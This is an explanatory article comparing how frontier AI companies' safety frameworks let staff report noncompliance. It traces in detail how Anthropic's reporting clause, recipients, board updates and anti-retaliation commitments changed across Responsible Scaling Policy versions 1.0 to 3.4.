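# How Frontier AI Safety Frameworks Let Staff Report Noncompliance

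## What a noncompliance reporting clause is

A noncompliance reporting clause is the part of an AI company's safety framework where the company explains how staff can report a suspected breach of that framework. The framework is a published document on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework. Only some frameworks contain a reporting clause, and the clauses differ a good deal in what they oblige the company to do.

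### Where the frameworks came from

A framework is mostly a set of if-then promises. The company names a capability it would consider dangerous, tests its models for it, and promises to add safeguards or hold the model back if the tests find it. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently minimized the risk.

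METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, compares these documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It identifies nine recurring elements, including capability thresholds, security for model weights (the files that hold a trained model), conditions for halting deployment, and accountability. In the December 2025 edition, METR found some accountability measure in all twelve frameworks it covered. Staff reporting is not one of the nine elements, though, so a framework can have an accountability section without any instructions for employees on where to report a suspected breach.

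The first frameworks date from late 2023. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Anthropic published its policy then, OpenAI published a beta version of its own, and METR published a primer on the idea. Most of the others came after an agreement at the AI Seoul Summit. On May 21, 2024, the UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Those without a framework promised to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. METR's survey covered three frameworks in August 2024 and twelve in March 2025.

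The commitments include a short section on accountability. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, the companies promise to adhere to their own risk commitments, including by "developing and continuously reviewing internal accountability and governance frameworks" and by assigning roles and sufficient resources. The text does not mention staff who notice a breach. The closest provision is a promise to encourage third parties to find and report flaws. The companies also promise to guard model weights against insider threats. Each company therefore had to decide whether accountability included a way for its employees to report noncompliance.

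Frameworks change often, so a statement about a clause holds only for a particular version. Anthropic published four versions of its framework between September 2023 and May 2025 and another five between February and July 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On September 1 it was still applying the Preparedness Framework to a new model, Astra (*Path to Astra*).

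The table gives the first and latest versions. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the EU go up to December 2025. The last row is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. One of its measures corresponds to the companies' reporting clauses.

| Document | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
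| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0, September 19, 2023 | 3.4, July 8, 2026 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 (rewrite under way in August 2026) |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0, May 2024 | 3.0, September 2025 (as of December 2025) |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | February 2025 (as of December 2025) |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | February 2025 (as of December 2025) |
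| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Draft, February 2025 | August 2025 (as of December 2025) |
| EU, General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | First draft, November 2024 | Final text, July 2025 (as of December 2025) |

### Why staff are often the first to notice a breach

Reading a framework doesn't show whether the company follows it. The evidence is in test logs, safeguard settings and records of launch decisions, and most of it stays inside the company. The Seoul commitments allow this, because signatories promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They also promised to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", in assessing whether a company adheres to its framework.

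One remedy, according to *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), is for a company to announce before training which internal and external teams will evaluate the model and what support they will have. Outsiders could then compare the announcement with what the company reports at release. This would expose a missing test but do much less to expose a badly run one.

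Anthropic's record has examples of both kinds of lapse. In October 2024 the company reviewed the first year of its policy and published a list of where it had fallen short, which is still on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It had completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of many attempts. In one domain the team had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin in the policy. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case. An outsider with the right dates might have worked out that the tests were late, but the other two lapses were visible only to people who knew how the team had built and run the tests.

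A larger case followed in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the filters had been off for 11 months. The information came from Anthropic's own Risk Report, which the company publishes periodically under its policy. It is not clear that this breached the framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company either to keep its practice in line with the safeguards it has described or to track and report noteworthy deviations, so disclosure is one way of complying.

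Outside reviewers can see more than the public, but the company sets the terms. In October 2026, three METR researchers examined one part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, the reviewers did not change their conclusions, and they expect different terms in future. Still, reviewers who start from the company's account can check its reasoning more easily than they can find what it omits.

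Anthropic also commissions a third-party review about once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. That review is closer to a compliance check, but by design it does not cover whether the outcomes were good. OpenAI is trying closer access. On November 16, 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced a pilot in which four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The protocols provide for an on-site environment and discussions with employees. If such arrangements last, outsiders may notice more for themselves, although they will still depend partly on what employees tell them.

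Staff can see more of Anthropic's risk reporting than the public can. Anthropic commits to sharing each final Risk Report, unredacted, with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Under the policy, employees who have seen the full report can raise concerns if they believe the public version leaves out too much for a reader to judge the risk. For this to work, they need somewhere to report those concerns.

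### The clause, the reporting policy and the law

A framework's reporting clause, the company's reporting policy and whistleblowing law all affect an employee who wants to report a breach, and people often confuse them.

The clause is a public statement by the company that anyone can read and compare with the previous version. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee responsible for implementing the policy, propose changes to the framework. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint directors. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what changed. A breach of the clause damages the company's credibility, and perhaps its staff's trust, but the framework provides for no fine and gives outsiders no way to enforce the clause. Anthropic describes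 its policy as voluntary and covers legal requirements that go beyond it in separate documents.

A reporting policy is the company document that sets out the reporting procedure, including which form or address to use, who opens the report, and how long an investigation takes. A clause may or may not refer to such a policy. Management can usually rewrite the policy without changing the framework, and a company may keep it internal. Anthropic released a substantially revised Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy to staff in February 2026 and posted it publicly on March 24, so for at least three weeks employees were working under a text that the public could not read. The revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. If a manager ignores a reporting policy, the first remedy is internal, which is little help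 when senior management is the problem.

Legislatures make whistleblowing law, and companies cannot amend it. The law is public, courts or regulators can enforce it, and it applies whether or not a company's framework has a reporting clause. But such laws generally protect only reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing made to particular recipients, so they may not cover a report that a company broke its own rules.

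Anthropic's late evaluations show that a framework and the law can cover different things. The company set the three-month interval itself and no law required it, so an employee who noticed the delay in 2024 would have had a clear case under the framework but probably none under any statute. An employee may also see a serious danger that the framework does not cover, and the law may then protect the employee even though the clause does not.

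Companies' safety frameworks are becoming less voluntary. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces regulation in California, New York and the EU partly to these frameworks. A legislature can also require a developer to follow its published framework, as California did in SB 53. The framework's wording then matters more than it did when the company first wrote it, and a vague clause becomes safer for the company.

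### Nine features of a clause

Two clauses that both promise "a process for raising concerns" can give an employee very different protection. Nine features account for most of the difference.

1. Who may report. Contractors and former employees may hold the same evidence as current staff, and a clause for "employees" can leave them out.
2. What may be reported. If the clause covers only breaches of the framework, it gives no route to someone who thinks the company followed its rules and the model is dangerous anyway.
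3. Who receives the report. The recipient, meaning the person or team to whom a report goes, needs enough authority to get records and to hold up a launch.
4. Anonymity. The company cannot identify the author of an anonymous report, whereas a confidential report leaves the author dependent on the discretion of the few people who know the name.
5. A bypass route. This is a rule that sends a report to someone else when it concerns the usual recipient, and without it the accused person may end up handling the accusation.
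6. A duty to investigate. A company that promises only to accept reports can keep its promise and never read them.
7. Reporting to the board. Directors can overrule the executives who approved a launch, but only if they hear that someone has objected to it.
8. Disclosure to the public. Outsiders otherwise have no means of knowing how many reports staff made, or how many were substantiated, meaning that an investigation found them correct.
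9. Protection from retaliation. Retaliation is any adverse treatment of a person because they made a report, and an employee who expects it will probably keep quiet however good the rest of the clause is.

Some of these features conflict. Anonymity makes retaliation harder, but it also makes investigation harder because the investigator may be unable to ask the author questions. Public disclosure helps outsiders judge the system, but in a small team even a brief description of a report can reveal who wrote it. A well-drafted clause can reduce both problems, for example by letting staff choose between anonymous and named reports.

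The other complication is that a feature missing from the clause may appear elsewhere. For example, a clause may leave out the bypass route while the company's reporting policy includes one. Staff then have the protection in practice for as long as management keeps it in the policy. If the policy is internal, outsiders may not find out when management removes it.

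## Anthropic's clause from 2023 to 2026

The nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contain three different reporting clauses. Version 1.0 had a two-sentence promise, versions 2.0 to 2.2 shared a full paragraph, and version 3.0 introduced a rewrite that remained in version 3.4. The table compares the three clauses on the nine features. "None" means that Anthropic made no promise on that feature in the clause or in the governance commitments around it.

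| Feature | Version 1.0 (from September 2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (from October 2024) | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 (from February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Not specified | "Anthropic staff" | "Anthropic staff" |
| What they may report | Noncompliance | Noncompliance, plus any issue related to the framework (in a footnote) | Noncompliance |
| Recipient | "An appropriate reporting chain" | The RSO | A choice, including the RSO and an executive who does not report to the RSO |
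| Anonymity | Anonymous feedback | Anonymous reports | Anonymous or named reports |
| Bypass route | None | Escalation to the board if the report concerns the RSO, under a separate policy | A board member among the recipients if the report concerns the RSO |
| Duty to investigate | None | Any potential breach, "reported or otherwise identified" | Reports received, promptly |
| Reporting to the board | Quarterly, on any deficiencies | Regularly, on substantial cases and trends | Quarterly, on all reports |
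| Disclosure to the public | None | Periodic information on internal reports | Optional notice of serious substantiated reports |
| Protection from retaliation | None | Under a separate policy | In the clause itself |

### Version 1.0: a policy to come

Staff reporting was the last of eight procedural commitments in the first framework. Anthropic (2023) promised to introduce a noncompliance reporting policy "as part of reaching ASL-3", and wrote that it should allow anonymous feedback and have "an appropriate reporting chain". ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a scale that Anthropic modeled loosely on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. A model belonged at level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself autonomously. Anthropic put its model at the time,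 Claude 2, at level 2. So in September 2023 the clause was only a promise to write a policy later, and it gave staff no way to report anything.

How much later is unclear. Anthropic required other level 3 measures by specific points. Security measures had to be ready before it trained a level 3 model, and misuse safeguards before it deployed one. "As part of reaching ASL-3" could mean either date. The phrase also fits poorly with the list's introduction, where Anthropic wrote that its procedural commitments applied at all safety levels.

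The delay mattered because the framework already bound Anthropic at level 2, so the company could breach it before it had a level 3 model. Anthropic had to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months. In 2024 it broke that rule by running evaluations three days late, when it did not yet have to give its staff a reporting policy.

Version 1.0 helped the directors more than the staff. Whether or not anyone complained, the RSO had to report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust on implementation each quarter, "explicitly noting any deficiencies", and sooner after a substantial failure. Under every later version of the clause, information about noncompliance goes only to the board, although the Trust now receives the company's Risk Reports, which cover some lapses.

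### Versions 2.0 to 2.2: one recipient

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the promise with a clause that applied immediately, dropping the level 3 condition while all its models were still at level 2. It committed to maintaining a process through which staff could anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of potential noncompliance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) repeated the clause word for word, as did version 2.2 six weeks later. The clause was in force for sixteen months.

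The clause's weak point was that reports went only to the RSO. The same section of the framework gave the RSO seven duties, which included approving training and deployment decisions, making judgment calls on what the framework meant, and receiving and addressing reports. If an employee thought that a team had tested a model badly and that the company had cleared it for release anyway, the RSO would have approved the release, would receive the complaint, and could dismiss it by deciding that the framework allowed such tests. A footnote reinforced this power by committing Anthropic to act on the judgment of the RSO or the chief executive where the text was unintentionally ambiguous, and to try to remove the ambiguity in the next version.

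Anthropic committed to establishing a policy that would protect reporters from retaliation and let them bypass the RSO, by setting out how to escalate reports about the RSO's conduct to one or more board members. The clause set no deadline for this policy. It also did not explain who would escalate an anonymous report about the RSO if the report had gone to the RSO.

Outsiders could not check whether the policy matched the clause until December 2025, fourteen months after the clause took effect. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, credits the journalist James Ball, writing in Transformer, with first reporting the policy's publication. Earlier, in the comments on *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, a post about the first framework, someone writing as an Anthropic employee played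 down the value of sharing the document. The commenter argued that what mattered was whether staff saw reporting as a real option, and said that they did. The commenter added that publishing internal documents takes review time and that readers may seize on a misinterpretation. The reply was that a company could publish the same material and still have a weak or fake system. That is true, but a published policy lets people check simple things, such as whether the promised route to the board exists.

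The 2.0 clause has the widest scope of the three. Anthropic committed to track and investigate any potential noncompliance, "reported or otherwise identified", so the duty also covered problems found through an internal audit or an incident. In a footnote to the RSO's duties, Anthropic said it would establish pathways for staff to raise any issue related to the framework, not only breaches, including "the overall risk levels of our models". The framework's transparency section also promised periodic releases of information on internal reports of potential noncompliance and on other difficulties Anthropic met in applying the framework.

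The RSO had to notify the board promptly of any noncompliance that posed material risk, and otherwise update it regularly on "substantial cases of noncompliance and overall trends". Cases with minimal additional risk could go into a quarterly summary. This left the RSO to judge which cases were substantial, so a complaint the RSO dismissed might never have reached a director.

### Version 3.0: more recipients and a better-informed board

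Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. Staff may now report noncompliance anonymously or by name, and they can choose who receives the report. The choices must include the RSO and at least one executive who does not work under the RSO, so an employee can take a complaint about a release to someone who does not work for the person who approved it.

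This solves only part of the problem, because the chief executive and the RSO together make the final decisions on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the deployment plans that follow from it. An executive who does not report to the RSO may well report to the chief executive. The framework has never had a bypass route for reports about the chief executive.

Under the new rule, at least one recipient of a report about the RSO must be a board member, so the report no longer has to be passed up to the board. The phrase "at least one recipient" does not prevent the RSO from being another, but the company could exclude the RSO in its reporting policy.

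Anthropic must now investigate reports "promptly" and document both the reports and its findings. Under version 2.2, it had to track potential breaches but was expressly required to document only the corrective action it took on substantiated reports, so it could have rejected a report without recording why.

The board gains most from the rewrite. Anthropic must update it every quarter on reports of potential noncompliance, "whether substantiated or not", so directors would now learn of reports the company had rejected and could ask why. California's SB 53 sets the same interval for informing officers and directors. The clause doesn't specify what an update must contain, though, so the number of reports alone might satisfy it. Like earlier versions, it also doesn't require Anthropic to tell the person who made a report what came of it.

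In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to have a policy that would protect reporters from retaliation, whereas in version 3.0 it promises directly to protect them. Management can't weaken this commitment by editing the reporting policy, because a change to the framework needs the board's approval. But version 3.0 also removed the requirement to have a reporting policy, and Anthropic now commits only to maintaining "a process". It has a policy, which it revised to match version 3.0, but it could withdraw the policy without breaching the framework.

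### What version 3.0 dropped

Version 3.0 no longer includes the promise to release information on internal reports, and nothing elsewhere in the document replaces it. The nearest equivalent is in the clause itself, which says that if Anthropic determines that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, it will promptly notify the board and "may provide public notice". A company can always publish news about itself, so this wording does not commit Anthropic to publishing anything. The old promise was vague, with no set interval or minimum content. A sentence or two each year might have satisfied it, but never releasing any information would have broken it.

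Risk Reports, which version 3.0 introduced, make up for some of this. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, covering noteworthy cases in which its safeguards deviated, even temporarily, from what it had described before, and any goals it missed in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, its public plan for safety work. The public learned of the contractor chats without bioweapon filters through a Risk Report. In the same report, as Constantin noted, Anthropic downgraded its own February verdict. Unlike the old promise, Risk Reports have a schedule, and they probably provide more detail than a summary of staff reports would have. But their readers may not learn whether an employee had raised a problem, or how long the company took to respond.

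The duty to investigate has also narrowed, because it now begins "when we receive a report". The missing filters, for example, were off for 11 months and were disclosed in mid-August 2026, so the gap must have opened by September 2025, while version 2.2 was in force. If the gap was a potential breach, Anthropic had to investigate it under that version however it came to light, and the RSO had to tell the board promptly if it posed material risk. Under version 3.0, a breach that an auditor or a monitoring system finds triggers neither duty unless someone also files a report. The company would surely look into a gap of that size anyway, and the board receives every Risk Report, but the next one may be months away.

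Anthropic still promises regular internal reviews of how it implements the framework, and a third-party review about once a year. This commitment includes no duty to investigate or correct what the reviews find. The RSO's general responsibility for implementation presumably covers that, but it is much less specific than the old wording.

Whether the contractors could use the reporting process depends on how Anthropic interprets the word "staff". Since version 2.0, the clause has covered "Anthropic staff", a term the framework does not define. The next commitment, on non-disparagement agreements, lists employees, candidates and former employees, so Anthropic does name wider groups when it wants to include them. Contractors' access matters because people who chat with a model for a living may be the first to notice that it answers questions it should refuse.

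The footnote on wider concerns, number 14 in version 2.2, had two parts. Anthropic kept the promise to review its own compliance regularly, in the form of the internal review just described. It dropped the promise of pathways for raising any issue related to the framework, including overall risk levels. Two weeks before that change, on February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model reaches once it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. An employee who thought the judgment wrong could hardly have called it noncompliance, since the framework left the judgment to the company, but the footnote still entitled that employee to a pathway for raising the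 concern.

Staff still have some narrower ways to raise concerns. Under version 3.0, separate internal reviewers comment on each draft Risk Report, and their comments go to the chief executive and the RSO, then to the board and the Trust. This process hears only from people the company asks. Employees can also still object to redactions in the public version, but an objection leads to a compulsory outside review only if the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the Trust agrees with it and the report covers a "highly capable" model, which GovAI calls a very high bar. Anthropic also kept its promise not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that discourages people from raising safety concerns publicly, but the framework no longer has a general commitment about raising wider concerns inside the company.

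This loss matters more because, although the clause still covers potential noncompliance "with this policy", version 3.0 of the policy contains fewer substantive rules that Anthropic can break. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to withdraw a model it could not adequately safeguard or, where the problem was security, to delete the model's weights. In version 3.0, Anthropic moved its most demanding standards into recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. It describes its Roadmap goals as public and "not hard commitments". An employee who believes that a released model falls short of the industry recommendations has no breach to report. Most of the remaining firm duties are procedural, such as publishing Risk Reports on time, obtaining the right approvals, and either keeping safeguards as described or disclosing the change.

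### Versions 3.1 to 3.4: the clause stays the same

The clause in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, is identical to the one in version 3.0. Its number changed from 4.3 to 4.4 because Anthropic inserted a new commitment, to brief the Trust, before it. The changelog entries for versions 3.1 to 3.4 list no change to staff reporting. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a chapter on framework changes since the previous report, and none of the chapter's five headings concerns staff reporting. Version 3.4 still appears to be current in December 2026.

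Version 3.2, from April 2026, introduced briefings for the Trust and let it request an outside review of a Risk Report. The briefings cover model training, tests, safeguards and risk analyses. Noncompliance reports are not on the list, so the clause still gives the Trust no role.

In version 3.4, Anthropic reduced the promised audience for its unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance, as in version 3.0, to a group of at least 200. According to the changelog, some information material to the risk assessment is sensitive enough to need tighter compartments, especially as the company grows. That is reasonable, but fewer people can compare the full text with what they know and notice an omission. As a partial remedy, Anthropic must now disclose the existence of each redaction in the public version.

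Anthropic also reworded the requirement for internal comment on draft Risk Reports. By version 3.4, it promised to solicit "comprehensive internal feedback" and no longer specified that the reviewers must be separate. The changelog lists a change in the use of internal feedback under version 3.1 and describes that version's changes as mostly clarifications.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) also redefined the threshold at which AI counts as having automated AI research, and Anthropic revised the definition again in July. Anyone who wants to report that the company ignored this threshold has to check which definition applied at the time.

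### How Anthropic explained the changes

Anthropic has said little publicly about why it reworded the clause. No changelog entry from version 2.0 to version 3.4 mentions noncompliance reporting. The entry for 2.0 comes closest, with a paragraph on "internal and external accountability" that lists expanded duties for the RSO and new procedures for internal governance. The executive summary of version 2.0 does mention the anonymous process.

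The changelog lists version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the announcement for a summary and the reasoning. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that it wanted to reinforce what had worked well, improve the policy where necessary, and make its decision-making more transparent and accountable. The framework's introduction describes the governance commitments as "similar to those in our previous RSP". That description is fair for much of this clause, but it leaves out that Anthropic stopped promising information on internal reports and removed half the content of the footnote on wider concerns.

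This takes some work to find out because Anthropic's page of policy updates offers redlines, copies with the changes marked, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but not for 2.0 or 3.0, the two versions that changed the clause. The omission may not mean anything, since a redline of a complete rewrite would be nearly unreadable. But in version 2.2 the company had committed to recording "any differences from the prior draft" in a changelog, and an entry that records a rewrite and links to a blog post meets that commitment only loosely.

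### What Anthropic has published about its own noncompliance

The most detailed account is still the one from October 2024, when Anthropic listed where it had fallen short of version 1.0. Besides the late evaluations, the missing techniques and the tests that did not establish the safety margin, Anthropic reported that it had replaced the framework's placeholder tasks for testing a model's autonomy without updating the framework. An ambiguous passage could be read as requiring that update. Anthropic considered the new tests better.

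Anthropic remedied three of the four lapses by changing the text of the framework. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, removed the ambiguity about the autonomy tasks, and noted in the new version that it could not yet predict safety margins with confidence. For the missing techniques, it changed only its practice, by tracking the gaps systematically. The longer interval is defensible, because Anthropic had found that a three-month schedule pushed teams to run frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. But changing the text in response to a lapse means that an employee who reports a breach may see the company resolve it by permitting the conduct in the next version. The clause requires "appropriate and proportional corrective action" and does not rule this out.

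Anthropic found these four problems by reviewing its own conduct, and it does not credit any of them to a staff report. They are breaches "otherwise identified", a category that the duty to investigate no longer includes. Anthropic also concluded from the review that it needed a better process for tracking compliance.

As of May 26, 2026, Anthropic's page of policy updates had no count of noncompliance reports and no statement that there were none. Anthropic's promise to release such information periodically was in force from October 2024 to February 2026. Perhaps nobody filed a report. Anthropic may also have published something elsewhere, understood "periodically" to allow a gap of more than sixteen months, or failed to keep the promise. Outsiders have no good way to tell which of these happened, and since version 3.0 they have no commitment to point to if they ask.

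The page also gives no information about the third-party compliance review, including who the reviewer is or what the result was. Anthropic first promised roughly annual reviews in October 2024, so the first was due around autumn 2025 and the second around autumn 2026. Anthropic committed to commissioning the review but never to publishing it, so the omission breaks no promise. Version 2.2 listed the review among measures meant "to enable examination of our actions", which might have led a reader to expect publication. Version 3.0 lists it among the general governance commitments.

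Even a published review might not show how well staff reporting works. The reviewer assesses whether Anthropic followed its "main procedural commitments", and the company has not made clear whether these include the reporting clause. In 2024, Anthropic expected to keep adjusting its list of these commitments.

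## How Anthropic's reporting policy carries out its clause

Anthropic had a reporting policy before its framework required one. In May 2024, the company wrote in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* that employees could now anonymously report concerns about the framework to the RSO. It has since published two editions of the RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy. The first was published in December 2025 and the second in March 2026, though staff had been using the second since February.

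The clause changed between the two editions, so the December edition has to be compared with version 2.2 of the framework and the February edition with version 3.0.

### An employee's account from 2024

An Anthropic employee described the channel on a public forum in 2024, after other users asked who handled the complaints. The employee went through the reporting steps, stopping just before submitting a report. They could not remember the internal link to the policy and had to search for it, so they added a few alternative names to help others find it faster. The two-page policy explained its scope, whom it covered and the procedure, and linked to an outside company's reporting platform. Anyone on the internet could open the platform, so an employee could use it from a home computer or after leaving Anthropic.

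The platform accepted documents and gave each reporter a random password, which they could use to log in later, add information and exchange messages. Investigators could therefore ask an anonymous reporter questions if the reporter logged in again.

Reports went by default to the RSO, then Sam McCandlish. A reporter who did not trust the RSO could go to the board instead, where Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's President and a director, was responsible for such reports. Another user pointed out that this was a poor route for a complaint about the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is her brother. The employee accepted that it might be uncomfortable, said they would probably email a different director, and offered to suggest that Anthropic add that option.

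This account comes from one person, who trusted the company. They wrote that in practice they would just raise a concern in whichever Slack channel seemed appropriate, and that they were confident colleagues would welcome it. The account is good evidence of how an employee submitted a report, but almost none of what happened next, because nobody in the discussion described a real report that had gone through the platform.

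### A report under each edition

A researcher might notice that one of Anthropic's publicly described safeguards has been off for a month and that nobody seems to have recorded it.

In December 2025 the researcher would have used NAVEX, a commercial system for reporting misconduct, and the report would have gone to the RSO, who would also have decided whether the case was substantial enough for the board. AIWI, which reviewed the edition the week it was published, identified the RSO as Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder. NAVEX could keep the researcher's name from the RSO, but it didn't help if the RSO did nothing.

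Under the February 2026 edition, the researcher can use the third-party tool or send an email. Anthropic's Integrity and Compliance team manages the case, and the researcher chooses which senior leader receives the report. The clause in version 3.0 covers the remaining steps, from a prompt investigation to the quarterly board update.

The case manager is probably the most useful addition for an ordinary report. If the RSO had ignored a report in December 2025, possibly nobody else at Anthropic would have known. A separate team now manages the case and keeps its own record, which makes it harder for a recipient to suppress the report. But the team's role exists only in the reporting policy, which management can rewrite, and the team's independence depends on whom it answers to inside the company.

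| | 2024, as the employee described it | December 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to report | Third-party platform | Third-party platform (NAVEX) | Third-party tool or email |
| Usual recipient | The RSO | The RSO | A senior leader whom the reporter chooses |
| Recipient if the report accuses the RSO | The board, through Daniela Amodei | The President | "Another senior leader" |
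| Informal questions | Slack, by custom | No provision | A conversation that does not count as a report |

### A report that accuses the RSO

The case is harder if the researcher believes the RSO approved a model for release knowing that the risk assessment was incomplete. The RSO cannot credibly investigate their own decision, so the report needs to go through the route that bypasses the RSO.

Under the December 2025 edition, reports went directly to the President. The clause then in force required a policy for escalating such reports to one or more board members. Anthropic met this requirement because its President, Daniela Amodei, was also a director. The employee had named her in 2024, which suggests that the route had been in place for some time before outsiders could read about it.

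The route was still weak. Daniela Amodei was a director, but she was also a senior executive who worked with the RSO every day, and her brother shares the final decision on releases with the RSO. A director from outside the company would have been better placed to doubt the RSO and her brother. The report also reached a director only because the President happened to be one. If Anthropic had appointed a President who was not on the board, the same policy text would no longer have matched the clause.

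Under the February 2026 edition, a report about the RSO goes to "another senior leader". The word "another" appears to mean that the RSO has no role in handling the report, a question the new clause left open.

The clause requires that a board member receive the report, but the published policy does not show whether one does. Anthropic blanked out the names of the leaders who can receive reports, and a senior leader need not be a director. If the leader is Daniela Amodei, the policy satisfies the clause and the route is the same as before. If the leader is an executive without a board seat, the policy falls short of the clause, unless Anthropic also sends the report to a director under some other procedure. The list most likely includes a director, since Anthropic revised the policy to match version 3.0. Outsiders cannot confirm this from the published copy, and in December one of them did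 not take it on trust.

The quarterly update is only a partial substitute for giving directors the report itself, which would let them read the evidence and object before a release. Through the update, directors should learn within about three months that someone made a report about the RSO, but they might receive only a summary, and it might come after the model in question had been released.

Outsiders cannot check the list, though Anthropic presumably left the names visible to its own staff. Anthropic may have a good reason for hiding the names, such as protecting the leaders from harassment, but it could have removed the doubt without naming anyone by writing "a member of the board" instead of "another senior leader". The outside reviewer Anthropic commissions each year could also answer the question quickly with an unredacted copy.

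The published policy also does not resolve the 2024 objection about the chief executive. The list of leaders may now include someone suitable to receive a complaint about Dario Amodei, but the framework does not require it, and readers cannot tell because the names are blanked out.

In a survey for *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's assessment of AI companies, Anthropic answered that its whistleblowing function could independently start investigations, including of senior management, and hire outside experts without approval. Those powers would matter a good deal in a case against the RSO. However, Anthropic gave this answer by ticking a box on a form, and OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind ticked the same box.

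### Conversations that are not reports

The informal route in the February edition is useful because much of the framework calls for judgment, and an employee may not know whether a late document or a changed test is a breach. Asking someone is easier than filing an accusation. James Ball, who has worked with many whistleblowers, wrote in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that they usually raise a concern informally, often more than once, before they try an official channel.

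However, an informal conversation triggers no investigation. Anthropic's duties under the clause begin only with a report, so the company can handle an informal concern badly without breaching them. For example, in the months before Anthropic disclosed that filters against biological weapons had been off for its contractors' chats, an employee might have asked informally whether that was allowed. If a colleague had wrongly said yes, the matter would have ended there, and the directors would not have seen it in their quarterly update.

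An employee can still file a report after the conversation, but may not do so if they believe that telling someone in authority already counted as one. Anthropic could reduce this risk by having the person who takes the question ask at the end whether the employee wants to make a report, and by including the number of informal questions in the board's updates.

### Limits on anonymity and scope

Anthropic guarantees anonymity only in the third-party tool. An email normally carries the sender's name, and in a conversation the other person knows who is asking. These two routes, both of which Anthropic added in February, are therefore unsuitable for an employee who wants to stay anonymous, and someone who does not read the policy closely could choose the wrong one. The clause allows this because it requires only that the process accept anonymous reports, not that every channel be anonymous.

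The tool also does not protect someone whose report contains facts that only they could know. Another user raised this problem in 2024, and the employee replied that Anthropic could do little about it beyond its strong commitment against retaliation. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Anthropic answered that its policy set out disciplinary consequences for people who retaliate and a documented procedure for investigating claims of retaliation. It did not select the third option, concrete remedies for the victim such as compensation or reinstatement, which would matter most to an employee who lost a job after making a report.

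The policy is also limited in scope, because it covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. On its Transparency Hub, a set of pages on its voluntary commitments, Anthropic (2026) lists three main channels for staff with safety concerns: an emergency system for incidents of harmful use, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and a channel for potential breaches of that policy. It describes only the last as anonymous, although it says confidentiality protections apply to the channels in general.

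In version 3.0 of the framework, Anthropic dropped its promise of a pathway for wider concerns. The forum partly makes up for this, and such a pathway still existed as of July 2026. But an employee who thinks a model is dangerous even though the company followed its rules gets a forum for suggestions, and Anthropic has no duty to investigate.

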